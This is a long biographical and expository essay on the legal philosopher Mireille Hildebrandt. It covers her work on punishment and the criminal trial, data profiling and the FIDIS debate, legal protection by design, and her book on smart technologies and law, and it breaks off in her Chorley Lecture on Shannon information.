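# Mireille Hildebrandt: a career from criminal law philosophy to law and computing

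## Who is Mireille Hildebrandt, and what did she study before computing?

Mireille Hildebrandt (born 1958) is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who writes about law and computing. Most of her work concerns the rule of law and what happens to it when computers sort people and help make decisions about them. The rule of law is the principle that law binds those in power and that people can contest decisions before independent courts. Her first field was the philosophy of criminal law, where she asked what punishment is and why a state should have to hold a trial before it punishes anyone.

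She started at Erasmus University Rotterdam, where she became associate professor of jurisprudence (the theory of law). From 2002 she was seconded as a senior researcher to the Law, Science, Technology and Society research group (LSTS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), according to a speaker's biography from the analyst firm KuppingerCole. In January 2011 she took up a chair in a computer science institute at Radboud University Nijmegen. She later also became a research professor at the VUB, and has been professor emerita since 2024.

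### From anthropology to law

Hildebrandt began with "a taste of cultural anthropology", according to her bepress profile, *About Mireille Hildebrandt*. She then switched to law, earning her degree at Leiden and writing a doctoral thesis at Erasmus on the philosophy of criminal law. The profile includes neither her reason for switching nor a supervisor's name. She continued to use anthropology in her thesis, which draws on legal anthropology and legal history as well as philosophy.

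In 2011 Hildebrandt, M.-C. Foblets and J. Steenbergen edited a *liber amicorum*, a book of essays by friends and colleagues, for the legal philosopher René Foqué. The book is good evidence that she and Foqué had a professional tie, but only weak evidence that he supervised her thesis. One chapter, *Wat is instrumentaliteit?* (2011), or "What is instrumentality?", is about a concept that was already central to Hildebrandt's account of the criminal trial.

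### The thesis on punishment and trial

Kluwer published Hildebrandt's thesis, *Straf(begrip) en procesbeginsel*, in 2002 as a 571-page book. The title means roughly "(The concept of) punishment and the principle of trial". The subtitle describes an inquiry, prompted by the settlement of criminal cases by consent, into the meaning of punishment and of its concept, and into the value of the principle of trial.

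Settlement by consent was then about eighty years old in the Netherlands, where the legislature introduced the *transactie* in 1921. Malsch (2023) explains in *Over de dubbeltjes in het recht* that the suspect and the public prosecutor make an agreement that prevents prosecution. Typically the suspect pays money and the case never reaches a judge. Prosecutors can also drop a case on conditions that the suspect accepts.

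This fits badly with the design of Dutch criminal procedure. In *De strafrechtelijke overeenkomst*, a later thesis on agreements in criminal law, Crijns (2010) points out that the 1926 Code of Criminal Procedure rests on one-sided public power. The prosecutor investigates and charges, and a judge decides the outcome, without needing the suspect's agreement. Crijns thinks the code more or less presumes that the two sides disagree. In practice, by Crijns's account, deals had become routine, and the system could not have run smoothly without them. Some ended a case without a trial, others shortened the trial, and others secured a suspect's testimony against somebody else.

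The main argument for settling cases is that resources are scarce. Crijns and Kool (2017), in *Afscheid van de klassieke strafrechtelijke procedure?*, note that prosecutors have for decades settled large numbers of fairly light offences that are easy to establish. They add that the capacity this frees may allow some response to offences that would otherwise get none, a point critics of settlement tend to leave out.

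Against this, Crijns lists objections based on the general interest, publicity, the search for truth and the right of access to a judge. When a prosecutor and a suspect settle, no independent person has tested whether the suspect did it, and the public has seen nothing. An innocent suspect who dreads appearing in court may well pay to avoid it. Malsch adds that other countries usually give an independent judge some role in reviewing such settlements, while the Netherlands does so less or not at all.

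The "principle of trial" in Hildebrandt's title belongs to this dispute. Dutch criminal law once recognised a duty of trial, which Crijns and Kool define as the rule that criminal law could take effect only through adjudication. They refer readers to Hildebrandt's thesis for the content and reach of that duty. A legal system can abandon the strict duty and still hold to the principle that trial before a judge has a value which must be considered when cases are settled. The dispute is over how much value it has. Crijns and Kool doubt that the full trial was ever the normal way of dealing with criminal cases.

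The *transactie*, in which Crijns and Kool say the suspect buys off the prosecutor's right to prosecute, shows why punishment and trial belong in one book. If punishment is any unpleasant burden that follows an offence, the payment is punishment and a trial is just an expensive way to deliver it. In her 2006 chapter on the trial, Hildebrandt takes the view that punishment also includes public censure of somebody who has had to answer for a wrong. On that view, the payment is not punishment, and the trial is part of what makes punishment what it is.

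Her profile describes the method of the thesis as a "hermeneutic phenomenology of punishment". Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and phenomenology is the study of how things appear to people in experience. Together they lead to the question of what punishment means to the people who impose it, undergo it and watch it. Losing a hundred euros can be a fine, a tax or a bad bet, depending on a shared practice that people have to interpret. Legal history and anthropology help here because they show practices in which a payment after a wrong meant something else, such as the end of a feud between families.

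This approach can't establish whether punishment reduces crime, and participants may disagree about what a punishment means. A company that budgets for its fines, for example, probably experiences them as a cost. But the approach suits Hildebrandt's problem, because whether a settlement counts as punishment is a question about meaning.

Wiersinga (2004) reviewed Hildebrandt's Rotterdam dissertation, *Straf(begrip) en procesbeginsel*, for the *Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy*. Crijns and Kool were still citing the dissertation in 2017, on both the duty of trial and the right to a fair trial.

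In February 2008 a new act introduced the *strafbeschikking*, or penal order, which lets prosecutors establish guilt and impose a penalty themselves. The suspect's consent is no longer the legal basis for the penalty, and a suspect who wants a judge to hear the case has to lodge an objection. Under a fast-track scheme, prosecutors aim to announce their decision within six hours of arrest. Under the constitution, only courts can still impose prison sentences. Crijns and Kool think the full trial is unlikely to return as the standard model, while Malsch argues against any further extension of procedures that reduce the judge's role. The 2002 thesis therefore dealt with a milder form of the problem than Dutch lawyers face now, since a *transactie* required the suspect's consent.

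### Confession, bargaining and history

Hildebrandt had worked on shortcuts through criminal procedure before the thesis. In 1993 she studied the idea of a separate procedure for suspects who confess. There are still reasons to hold a trial after a confession, even though it seems to remove the main one, a dispute over the facts. People sometimes confess falsely, and even a true confession leaves open what the admitted facts amount to in law and what sentence they deserve.

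She also wrote on plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. This can make trials rare, and the United States is the usual example. The share of federal criminal cases there that went to trial fell from 15 percent in 1962 to 5 percent in 2002, according to Marc Galanter's figures in Perlego's *Trials*, a collection of extracts from academic books. Her book on the Dutch legal historian P.W.A. Immink reflects the historical side of these interests.

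### "Trial and 'Fair Trial'"

In ordinary legal use, a fair trial is a hearing in which the accused can answer the charge and contest the evidence before an independent judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees one. Hildebrandt (2006) gave the term a more exact sense in *Trial and 'fair trial': From Peer to Subject to Citizen*, a chapter that grew out of workshops in Glasgow and Stirling in 2005. It appeared in *The Trial on Trial*, a volume about the aims of criminal trials and their place in a democracy.

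The argument starts from the observation that the legal tradition of continental Europe inherited written law, professional judges and document-based trials from royal jurisdiction. With these came the idea that a trial implements rules that already exist. (Perlego prints this passage under the names of the volume's editors, but its topic and wording fit Hildebrandt's chapter.)

Hildebrandt then says that people now expect a trial to identify the offender and to protect defendants against abuse of state power. She argues that identifying the offender is more than a "mechanical search for the truth", because convicting people also means censuring what they did and calling them to account.

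From there she reaches her main claim, that the procedure by which a state identifies offenders both creates and limits its power to punish. She calls this "double instrumentality" and reserves the term "fair trial" for trials that have it. For example, a state gains the authority to convict by following the rule that a court must hear the accused, and has no such authority if it ignores the rule, whatever the accused did. This is a stronger position than the familiar idea of a balance, in which each protection for the defendant weakens enforcement.

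Oriola Sallavaci, in another of the extracts on Perlego, describes the rival, instrumentalist view that trials exist primarily to reach accurate decisions, and that truth is a means to the proper use of penalties. Someone who holds this view has little reason to object to settlement when the evidence is overwhelming. For Hildebrandt, an accurate penalty without a hearing would still lack both the calling to account and the limit on the state. Defenders and critics of settlement seem to disagree mainly about what trials are for, which better evidence about error rates wouldn't resolve.

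Hildebrandt next argues that both adversarial and inquisitorial systems demonstrate the "fair trial" model, though she grants that they have different inspirations. In the adversarial trials of England and the United States, opposing lawyers present the case while the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial tradition of continental Europe, the judge takes an active part in the investigation. A model this broad can't do much to settle which system is better, but it can show where either one fails, such as when a state punishes someone without any procedure that could have prevented the punishment.

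The subtitle traces a historical shift from peer to subject to citizen. A peer stands among equals, a subject is under a king's jurisdiction, and a citizen can hold the state to its own law. Hildebrandt ends her outline of the chapter with the victim, whose status in the trial this account puts in question. If the trial governs what the state may do to the accused, the victim neither holds that power nor needs protection from it. Crijns and Kool, however, describe a growing political wish to give victims a firmer place in criminal justice.

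Hildebrandt returned to the subject in two later articles. In the first, from 2008, she and a co-author present the "fair trial" as a good way to construct public proof. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, "proof" means settling the matter at hand, and "public" means that the people concerned have access to the process and take part in it. Hildebrandt and her co-author recommend that organisers of citizens' juries on new technology adopt the constraints of a trial. In the second article, from 2010, she discusses emergencies that threaten the state's monopoly of violence and asks whether measures against such threats belong within criminal law at all, given how indeterminate an emergency is.

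### Criminal law and European identity

In *European criminal law and European identity*, Hildebrandt (2007) argues that people who live under one jurisdiction draw their sense of who they are partly from their legal tradition, and develop that tradition in turn. She gives criminal jurisdiction a crucial part in this process, rather than taking European identity as given and asking which criminal law would suit it. She was interested in legal traditions at the time, and in 2006 had published an interview with H. Patrick Glenn, a comparative lawyer known for his work on them.

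The article responded to developments in European Union law. At the time, the Union divided its business into "pillars". Member states decided economic matters in the first pillar largely by majority vote, while cooperation on crime belonged to the third, where governments kept a veto. The proposed Constitutional Treaty would have merged the two and put criminal law under majority rule and European democratic control. The treaty was not in force, but Hildebrandt reads two judgments of the European Court of Justice as achieving some of its aims anyway.

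She expects the change to turn criminal law *in* the Union, a collection of national systems, into criminal law *of* the Union. A Union identity would then develop alongside the national ones. Hildebrandt argues that further integration will produce such an identity in any case, so Europeans should ask what kind they want.

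## How did a philosopher of criminal law come to study data profiling?

Hildebrandt came to data profiling through her secondment from Rotterdam to LSTS in Brussels, which began in the year she published her thesis. There she worked with Serge Gutwirth and Paul De Hert, two legal scholars who wrote about privacy and data protection. Together they began studying profiling, which means inferring patterns from data and using them to predict or sort people.

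Criminal trials and data profiling both involve passing judgment on people. A defendant can answer back, but people often don't know when a company or government is using a profile to judge them. According to KuppingerCole, Hildebrandt's research interest at the time was the relationship between new technical infrastructure and the personal autonomy that constitutional democracy both presumes and produces.

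Much of this work took place in FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), an EU-funded research network on how people would identify themselves and others as more of life moved online. It ran from April 2004 to June 2009, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whose LSTS team led the work on profiling. The network's entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, *Towards a global dependability and security framework*, lists 23 participants and a coordinator in Frankfurt.

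Hildebrandt coordinated FIDIS's profiling work, which brought lawyers together with computer scientists. The first report, *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, appeared in 2005 under her name and that of James Backhouse of the London School of Economics. Eleven partners contributed to it. Later reports covered radio tags, software that recognises people by their behaviour, and the risk profiles that banks draw up of their clients.

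### A refused loan

Hildebrandt (2006) set out her basic argument in *Profiling*, an article in a German data protection journal. She mentions credit scoring there, and an invented case shows how the argument works.

Suppose a lender holds records on several hundred thousand past borrowers, including where they lived, what they bought and whether they repaid. Software searches the records for correlations and finds that 30 percent of borrowers who rent in certain streets, change phone company often and shop late at night have defaulted, compared with 10 percent of all borrowers. Nobody at the lender suspected this or can explain it. A woman who fits the description applies for a loan, and the lender turns her down even though she has never missed a payment.

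She can ask to see her own file, and everything in it is correct. But the file doesn't contain the reason for the refusal, which is a pattern in other people's data.

Hildebrandt calls such a pattern a non-distributive group profile, because it is true only of the group as a whole. A distributive profile fits every member, as "unmarried" fits every bachelor. Seventy percent of the woman's group repaid their loans, but whether she would depends on things the lender hasn't looked at, such as her savings. In Hildebrandt's own example, a group of people with red hair and blue eyes has an 88 percent probability of a skin disease, but one member's risk may be much lower, depending on age, exposure to the sun and diet.

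If the lender knows nothing else about her, 30 percent is its best estimate. Hildebrandt doesn't object to generalising as such, since people do it all the time. But she counts it as illegitimate discrimination when somebody makes a decision with serious consequences by presuming, without further information, that the profile fits.

European law gave the woman little help. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered only data about identifiable people, so it didn't apply when a lender built the profile from anonymized records. The profile might gain protection as personal data, but only after the lender had attached it to her name. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but Hildebrandt expected such decisions to multiply if people didn't exercise that right. The right also gave nobody access to the group profiles themselves,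 which a company could even claim as intellectual property.

Hildebrandt concluded that people need legal and technical means to anticipate which profiles others may apply to them, and to contest both the profile and its use in their case. In the example, the woman would learn in advance that late-night shopping counts against her, and could show that she works night shifts. A legal right alone wouldn't be enough, because nobody can check a constantly changing profile by hand. She would also need software, perhaps a digital assistant that exchanges information with the systems around her and works out how they are likely to classify her.

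Hildebrandt called such software transparency-enhancing technologies. Engineers already had privacy-enhancing technologies, which hide personal data, but a lender can find a pattern using only anonymous records. An obvious objection to transparency is that applicants who know the pattern can game it, which would make the profile less useful. Hildebrandt leaves this problem largely unexamined in her article.

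The woman at least received a refusal, whereas under Ambient Intelligence she might never see the offer. Ambient Intelligence was a vision from the 2000s of surroundings that monitor people and adapt to their inferred preferences. Sensors and radio tags would supply the data, and the surroundings would adjust anything from the room temperature to somebody's travel plans. To do this smoothly, machines would have to act on profiles without asking people first. Paul Horn, an IBM executive, called such self-managing technology autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that adjusts the heart rate without conscious effort. Hildebrandt grants that it could relieve people of tiresome choices, but she worries that they would end up in a "golden cage", where they rarely encounter anything they are predicted to dislike. She follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in thinking that democracy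 depends on such encounters.

### The FIDIS debate on profiling and democracy

Hildebrandt, Gutwirth and De Hert developed these concerns in *Implications of profiling practices on democracy and rule of law*, known within FIDIS as D7.4. Hildebrandt and Gutwirth (2005) edited the report, which includes replies from four members of the FIDIS network and an answer from the main authors. The introduction calls this exchange "a kind of experiment", in which legal philosophers put their case to readers from other fields.

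The three main authors didn't fully agree. Gutwirth and De Hert distinguish "tools of opacity", which forbid others to look into people's lives, from "tools of transparency", which let others process data if they account for what they do. They thought profiling mostly called for transparency and that existing data protection principles were a good place to start. Hildebrandt was more sceptical, as noted in the conclusions of the FIDIS report.

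In her chapter of the FIDIS report, Hildebrandt argues that the directive relied on a kind of consent that hardly exists in practice. People don't notice most data collection, and if they did, the number of decisions would paralyse them. The directive also gave extra protection to sensitive data, on matters such as health and religion, although profilers can discriminate just as well using knowledge inferred from trivial data. And it left out criminal law, which troubled her because she agreed with Montesquieu that how a state organises criminal procedure largely determines whether its people are free.

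Hildebrandt also applied "double instrumentality", a term she used in her work on the fair trial, to data protection law, which gives organisations the power to process data and also limits that power. She therefore resists separating rules that permit processing from rules that forbid it. Gutwirth and De Hert later came close to her view of the directive's limits when they suggested, in their chapter of *Profiling the European Citizen*, that if the definition of personal data gets in the way, it may be time to protect data in general.

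Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University wrote the most critical reply. He says in the FIDIS report that he is playing devil's advocate and sometimes exaggerating, but his main objection is serious. He divides profiling into collecting data, making profiles and using them. In his view, only use has consequences, and these are likely to be grave mainly when a profile decides a request that is vital to somebody. He asks for convincing examples and figures on harm, and finds neither in the main chapters.

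Koops also thought privacy was the wrong issue. If a lender judges somebody by irrelevant criteria, the wrong is unfair treatment, and he wanted anti-discrimination law to deal with it. He thought trying to prevent data collection was hopeless, and proposed in the FIDIS report that the law should instead demand decency in how people use data. Hildebrandt had claimed that profiling can affect people's sense of self. Koops replied that genes, schooling and a mother's job affect it too, and that nobody had shown how much profiling adds. He believed the rule of law was safe, but admits in the report that this was a "gut feeling".

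The FIDIS report answered that the stages overlap, since profilers keep collecting data and adjusting a profile while they use it. It also argued that mass data collection shifts power towards whoever can access the data, even if nobody abuses it. As for decency, it pointed out that people invented the rule of law because they couldn't count on those in power to be decent.

That last answer is good, but Koops had the stronger case on evidence. The authors were right that theory could guide empirical research, but that doesn't show that profiling had harmed anyone. The practical disagreement was narrower than the tone suggests. A loan can be a vital request, so Koops would probably also want the law to apply when the woman is refused one. They differed over whether it should apply earlier, when the lender makes the profile. One reason to apply it then is that an applicant who can't find out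 what a profile contains will struggle to prove that it was unfair.

In the FIDIS report, Koops suggested that consumers could profile the powerful in return, since they were already comparing prices online and rating hotels. The authors liked the idea but thought it would work only with legal and technical support. They compared it to "equality of arms", the principle that a defendant must have a fair chance against the prosecution.

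Yannopoulos, an engineer in Athens, accepted Hildebrandt's account of the danger but doubted that the public would do anything about it. He was willing to bet that the average person would sell a passport number for about €20, and he noted in the FIDIS report that most supermarket customers hand over their shopping history for a discount of around one percent. He proposed open-source software so that people could check what systems did with their data. The authors replied in the same report that his technical solution would also need the law, because trade secrets and intellectual property were legal matters.

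Meints, who worked for a German privacy commissioner, said that regulators lacked the resources to enforce the directive, a problem he saw in all legislation. According to the FIDIS report, the authors thought the problem was instead typical of administrative law, which relies on governments to monitor and punish violations, and took it as a further reason to build legal norms into technology. Backhouse stressed the benefits of profiling, such as sensors in patients' homes that could trigger treatment, and called for a social contract between profilers and the people they profile.

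### Who is liable when people and machines act together?

Hildebrandt brought the subject back to criminal law in *Ambient Intelligence, Criminal Liability and Democracy* (2008). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Ambient Intelligence relies on intelligence spread across many people and machines. This makes it hard to say who caused an event and who acted, and criminal liability normally depends on both.

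Suppose a car is meant to detect when its driver is tired and stop, but it fails to, and the driver hits a cyclist. The driver relied on the car, the manufacturer relied on a software supplier, and the software may have adjusted itself since the sale. The driver, manufacturer and supplier each contributed to the accident, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen it. On Hildebrandt's account, punishment involves censuring somebody who can answer for a wrong, so blaming the car solves nothing. Criminal law has dealt with shared causes before, for example in factory accidents, but the difficulty grows when machines make more of the decisions and the people involved understand less about how they are made.

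A smart car's designers can make it impossible for people to break a rule, which also raises the democratic question of who decides which rules to enforce this way.

### How laws and devices steer conduct

Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, compares how law and technology steer people. She uses "normativity" to mean the way a law or a device invites, enforces, discourages or rules out kinds of behaviour. The word doesn't imply that the effect is good or intended.

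Her first example is the Berlin key, which she takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A resident opens the door by pushing the key through the keyhole to the other side. Once inside, the resident can close the door only by turning the key, which locks it. This works more reliably than any notice asking residents to lock up.

She then borrows the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern something people can do anyway. A driver who breaks the speed limit, for example, is still driving. Constitutive rules determine whether something exists at all, so a couple who skip the required registration aren't married. Hildebrandt applies this distinction to devices in the home. A display that shows how much electricity a shower uses is regulative, since the occupants can ignore it. A system that blocks the washing machine for the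 rest of the day once the household passes a limit is constitutive.

The parallel isn't exact, because marriage is a legal status, while a household with a blocked washing machine can still wash its clothes by hand. Hildebrandt also concedes that people who constantly monitor themselves may end up under stricter discipline than any automatic block would impose. Still, the distinction she needs between devices that leave people a choice and devices that take it away is clear enough.

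Written law nearly always leaves people able to disobey it. A state can cancel somebody's licence, but the person can still start the car. A car that detects fatigue could prevent the driver from going on. Hildebrandt doesn't conclude that such technology is bad. Designers could leave the decision with the driver, for instance by making the accelerator harder to press above the speed limit. She rejects both the idea that technology is a neutral means of carrying out policy and the idea that it inevitably controls people. But she takes seriously other legal scholars' warning that people lose some of their freedom and accountability if nobody can commit a crime.

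Hildebrandt argues that law itself also depends on a technology. Writing and print separate authors from readers, who then have to interpret the text. As printed rules multiplied, societies needed professional lawyers to keep them coherent, which gave law some independence from rulers. Citizens could then go to court and use the state's authority against it. Hildebrandt also credits the division of power between legislature, administration and courts, and print alone can't explain these protections, since authoritarian governments print statutes too. She argues that lawyers shouldn't assume the protections will survive when devices guide more of what people do.

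She therefore proposes that lawmakers build some legal protections into the technologies that threaten them. For example, a right of access to profiles should come with tools that provide the access, because rights of this kind are "paper dragons" without them. She had already called this approach Ambient Law in 2006, and a later FIDIS report covered it. Ambient Law would need democratic approval, and people would have to be able to contest how the technology applies to them.

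A reviewer asked whether an electronic tag on a suspect awaiting trial would be an example. Hildebrandt said no, because the tag only carries out a written rule. She wanted the protection itself to be part of the system. She also criticised Lawrence Lessig, the American lawyer who had argued in 1999 that computer code regulates people much as law does. In her view, he treated law and code as separate domains and left the lack of democratic control unsolved.

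Hildebrandt herself raises the main difficulty with Ambient Law. She values written law because people can argue about what it means, and software that applies a rule automatically leaves less room for argument. She asks whether legal norms can be built into technology and stay open to argument, but doesn't fully answer the question. FIDIS researchers took up a related question in their report on Ambient Law, asking whether it could protect privacy and non-discrimination while helping to realise the potential of Ambient Intelligence. Hildebrandt kept looking for an answer in her later work on legal protection by design.

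### A trial for new technology

Democratic approval requires a procedure, and Hildebrandt turned to the fair trial for one. She and Gutwirth wrote a 2008 article about citizens' juries, "Public Proof in Courts and Jury Trials". In *Legal and Technological Normativity*, she argues that such a procedure should require scientists and engineers to present their case to the people who will "suffer or enjoy the consequences" of a technology, early enough for those people to influence research and design.

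For smart meters, this could mean that an energy company has to defend its design before a panel of residents, with critics free to question its experts. The comparison with a trial is limited, because a court judges something that has already happened, while the panel would have to judge effects that nobody has seen yet. But the model protects against a familiar weakness of public consultation, where the organiser supplies all the evidence.

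### Four edited volumes

Hildebrandt and Gutwirth turned the FIDIS research into *Profiling the European Citizen* (2008). The book aimed to explain what profiling is, where organisations use it and how it affects democracy and the rule of law. Koops repeated his scepticism in one of its commentaries. In *Being Profiled*, Bayamlioğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues (2018) brought together 23 scholars to revisit the subject. The new book "celebrates and mourns" the growing relevance of the 2008 book.

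By then she had also co-written the plan for a five-year LSTS project called "Law and Autonomic Computing: Mutual Transformations". The VUB also lists a competitive fellowship for her in 2008. With Antoinette Rouvroy, a researcher at the University of Namur, she edited *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* (2011), a dialogue between philosophers of law and philosophers of technology. They asked what happens to legal ideas such as intention and personhood when artificial systems need less human direction. In her own chapter, Hildebrandt (2011) returned to criminal liability and the difference between autonomic and autonomous thinking. A heartbeat is autonomic because it runs by itself, whereas autonomous people can reflect on what they are doing and change it.

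The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh reviewed the volume for the *Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy* in 2012. He welcomed it as original and historically informed, and liked its attention to traditions outside analytic philosophy. But he thought that it treated the philosophy of law less well than the philosophy of technology, and that it tried to cover too many concepts. He also wondered why the subject was urgent. In the opening chapter, Don Ihde denies that autonomic computing exists yet, and uses the picture of a fly in Amsterdam urinals to show how objects steer people. Coeckelbergh asked why anyone should discuss autonomic computing if low-tech objects raise the same problems. Hildebrandt's work on profiling suggests an answer, since a painted fly doesn't collect data on people or treat them differently from one another.

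Hildebrandt co-edited two more volumes in 2013. *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn*, edited with Katja de Vries, moved from future environments to practices already in use, such as behavioural advertising, personalised news and profiling by intelligence services. According to PhilPeople, its contributors considered how these practices affect the assumptions behind existing law. *Human Law and Computer Law*, edited with Jeanne Gaakeer, a scholar of law and literature, compares the effects of automated decision systems with those of written and unwritten law. Gaakeer's field suited a book about interpretation because judges and literary critics both have to work out what a text means, whereas a program executes a rule without interpreting it.

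## What did she teach and write as a professor in Nijmegen and Brussels?

By the time the two 2013 volumes appeared, Hildebrandt held a part-time chair in Smart Environments, Data Protection and the Rule of Law at Radboud University's Institute for Computing and Information Sciences in Nijmegen. She notes in a 2019 article that the VUB's research council appointed her to a tenured post as research professor of "Interfacing Law and Technology".

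The two universities give start dates for her Nijmegen chair that differ by a year. The VUB dates it from 1 January 2011. Radboud University's *Hildebrandt to be Professor Emerita from July 2024* credits her with 12.5 years of service up to July 2024, which implies January 2012, but it also dates her teaching there from 2011, so the earlier date is more likely. An author's note in the third 2010 issue of the Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy still lists her as an associate professor at Erasmus, so she probably left Rotterdam around the end of that year.

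It is less clear when her Brussels professorship began. She was using the title of professor by January 2016, and her senior research fellowship there entered its second term in October 2020. The researchportal.be page *Mireille Hildebrandt* lists a departmental affiliation from November 2014 that may mark the appointment, though she had belonged to the same department since 2007.

### Legal protection by design

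Hildebrandt had argued since 2006, under the name Ambient Law, that lawmakers should build legal protections into technology. She introduced the lasting name for this idea, legal protection by design, in a Dutch editorial, *Juridische bescherming ‘by design’?* (Hildebrandt, 2010). Bert-Jaap Koops, her sharpest critic in the FIDIS debate, wrote an article with her on the same theme that year.

In the editorial, Hildebrandt gives the example of a carpet with wireless chips that communicate with the other electronics in a smart home. The system raises an alarm when it infers that the resident has fallen, which could let patients live at home for longer. But the resident has no way of knowing how the system classifies her or what follows from it. The Data Protection Directive gave the resident a right to learn the logic behind such processing, but a company could resist by citing trade secrets.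 Even if the company cooperated, Hildebrandt points out, nobody had the technical means to check whether its explanation was true.

Hildebrandt thinks that having engineers program the legal rule into the system is not a sufficient response. Translating a rule into code changes the rule, so the legislature would be handing part of its job to programmers. She also doubts that a rule people can't break is still law, as opposed to discipline or administration.

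She therefore keeps the two conditions she had set for Ambient Law, democratic approval and contestability, and specifies that people must be able to go to court to challenge both the rule and its application to them. For the carpet, a legislature might decide that data about falls should go only to the resident's doctor unless the resident chooses otherwise. The manufacturer would have to build in that default and a way for the resident to see and dispute what the system has inferred.

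Suppose a different law moves people into residential care after three falls, and software books the move after the third alarm. The software does what the programmer understood the law to require, but a dropped suitcase set off the third alarm. This is closer to what some American lawyers call "legal by design", where software complies with or enforces a rule automatically. In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt calls that phrase an oxymoron, because legal norms can't apply themselves. Somebody has to interpret them, and other people can then contest the interpretation.

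The concept of affordance supports this argument. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. A staircase affords climbing to most adults but not to somebody in a wheelchair, and a button for disputing an alarm affords little protection to a resident who never learns of the alarm. In *Affordance*, Hildebrandt also discusses hidden affordances, which a provider can use to influence people without their noticing. She likes the concept partly because it lets her say that technology makes some things possible or difficult without saying that it determines what people do.

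In her 2017 note *Saved by Design?*, written for a journal on the ethics of nanotechnology, Hildebrandt connects affordances with human capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do in their environment. She argues that safe design requires a legal obligation because designers' good intentions won't be enough.

She made a similar point to doctoral students in Sweden in 2020. In WASP's interview *Mireille Hildebrandt*, she said that developers need to understand the fundamental rights that already bind them before they define fairness or privacy for themselves.

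European law has moved some way towards her proposal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data protection by design, and Hildebrandt also counts the requirements for human oversight and record-keeping in the proposed AI Act as examples. These rules meet her first condition because they come from a legislature. They do less for the second, contestation, since records help someone already contesting a decision but don't give anyone the right to contest it. In 2010 she warned that building in contestation would be difficult, and it still looks like the hardest part of the proposal.

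In a separate article, Hildebrandt responds to the objection that all this is just technological enforcement. She replies that law already depends on the technology of writing. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep law and technology apart, but it doesn't solve the problem of contestation.

### The argument of *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*

The argument of Hildebrandt's 2015 book, *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, concludes with legal protection by design. She begins with stories about Diana, who lives in the "onlife world", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for a life in which online and offline are no longer separate. Jewell (2016) observes in a review that the stories let Hildebrandt discuss smart technology without depending on products that will soon be out of date.

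The argument starts with machines that have what she calls "mindless agency". They register what is happening around them, predict what people will do and act on the prediction, without being conscious. People interact with such machines rather than just using them, and need some idea of how the machines will respond.

She then considers what this puts at risk, which the publisher's summary of *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* lists as privacy, identity, autonomy, non-discrimination, due process and the presumption of innocence. If police software flags somebody as a likely offender, for instance, officers may treat that person as a suspect before any crime has happened. Hildebrandt postpones most discussion of existing law because she doesn't want to assume that it describes the problems correctly. She treats privacy as a public good that democracy needs, as well as something individuals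 want for themselves. In one chapter, she looks to Japan for a different way of living with animated things.

The book then turns to law and develops her 2008 argument that law depends on print into seven hallmarks of printed law. People can disagree about what written rules mean, so somebody has to decide. Hesitation is therefore part of how law works, whereas a computer needs unambiguous instructions.

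As in 2008, she warns that these qualities may not survive the move to computers. Lawmakers usually try to keep laws neutral between technologies so that the laws don't go out of date or favour one industry. Hildebrandt argues that neutrality sometimes requires rules about a specific technology. A law protecting sealed letters, for example, would protect people less and less as they switched to e-mail, unless lawmakers added a rule about e-mail.

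This brings her to the dilemma in the title. Without legal protection by design, she expects law to turn into administration or technological control. With it, she expects printed law to lose its dominance still, because computer systems will provide some of the legal protection. She doesn't expect written law to disappear, any more than speech disappeared when people began to write. The "ends" in the title also means the aims of law, which she takes to be justice, legal certainty and effectiveness.

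The argument is weakest in the step from print to computers. If print made contestable law possible, a society that stops relying on print might lose that kind of law. That is a good reason not to take the rule of law for granted, but a much weaker reason to expect "the end of law as we know it", because courts and parliaments can insist on written reasons for as long as they want to.

Jewell admired the book, and noted only that some readers might want more on the GDPR earlier. Five scholars, Roger Brownsword, Ryan Calo, Julie Cohen, Ian Kerr and Charles Raab, reviewed it for the journal *Critical Analysis of Law*. Kerr (2017), in *The Devil Is in the Defaults*, discusses defaults, which readers might think a minor topic. A default is how things stand unless somebody changes them, and Kerr distinguishes natural, technological, legal and normative defaults. For example, human memory is a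 natural default that the invention of writing shifted. Kerr was a friendly reader, and called Hildebrandt "my dear friend" in a 2019 post.

In *Law As an Affordance*, Hildebrandt (2016) replies to all five. She repeats that nobody can take the rule of law for granted in a world of predictive computing, but denies that this commits her to technological or any other kind of determinism. This more cautious version of her thesis is easier to defend than the book's talk of an ending.

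A conference biography, FARI's *Keynote speech 1*, credits the book with having foreseen "the current explosion of generative AI and personalised environments". The claim about personalised environments is fair, since they are the book's subject, but the claim about generative AI is a stretch. Both technologies rely on machine learning, and a chatbot can personalise what it tells people, but Hildebrandt's main concern in 2015 was with machines that predict behaviour and act first, while generative AI produces text, images and code on request.

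In her lecture that year, she said that neural networks were already doing "a pretty good job" of simulating human language, and predicted that within ten years most lawyers would depend on machine learning for an overview of legislation, case law and even legal arguments. Many lawyers now use language models in roughly this way.

### The Chorley Lecture: two meanings of information

The *Modern Law Review* invited Hildebrandt to give its Chorley Lecture in 2015 and published it the following January as *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*. In it, Hildebrandt (2016) asks what happens if lawyers take seriously the computer scientist's natural assumption that law is information.

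Hildebrandt starts from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon measured information by how surprising a message is, regardless of its meaning. In the standard formula, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a verdict as uncertain as a coin toss carries one bit and a verdict known in advance carries none. In her example, somebody who deliberately hits another person with an iPad, without justification, will certainly be liable for the harm, so the ruling contains no information in Shannon's sense.

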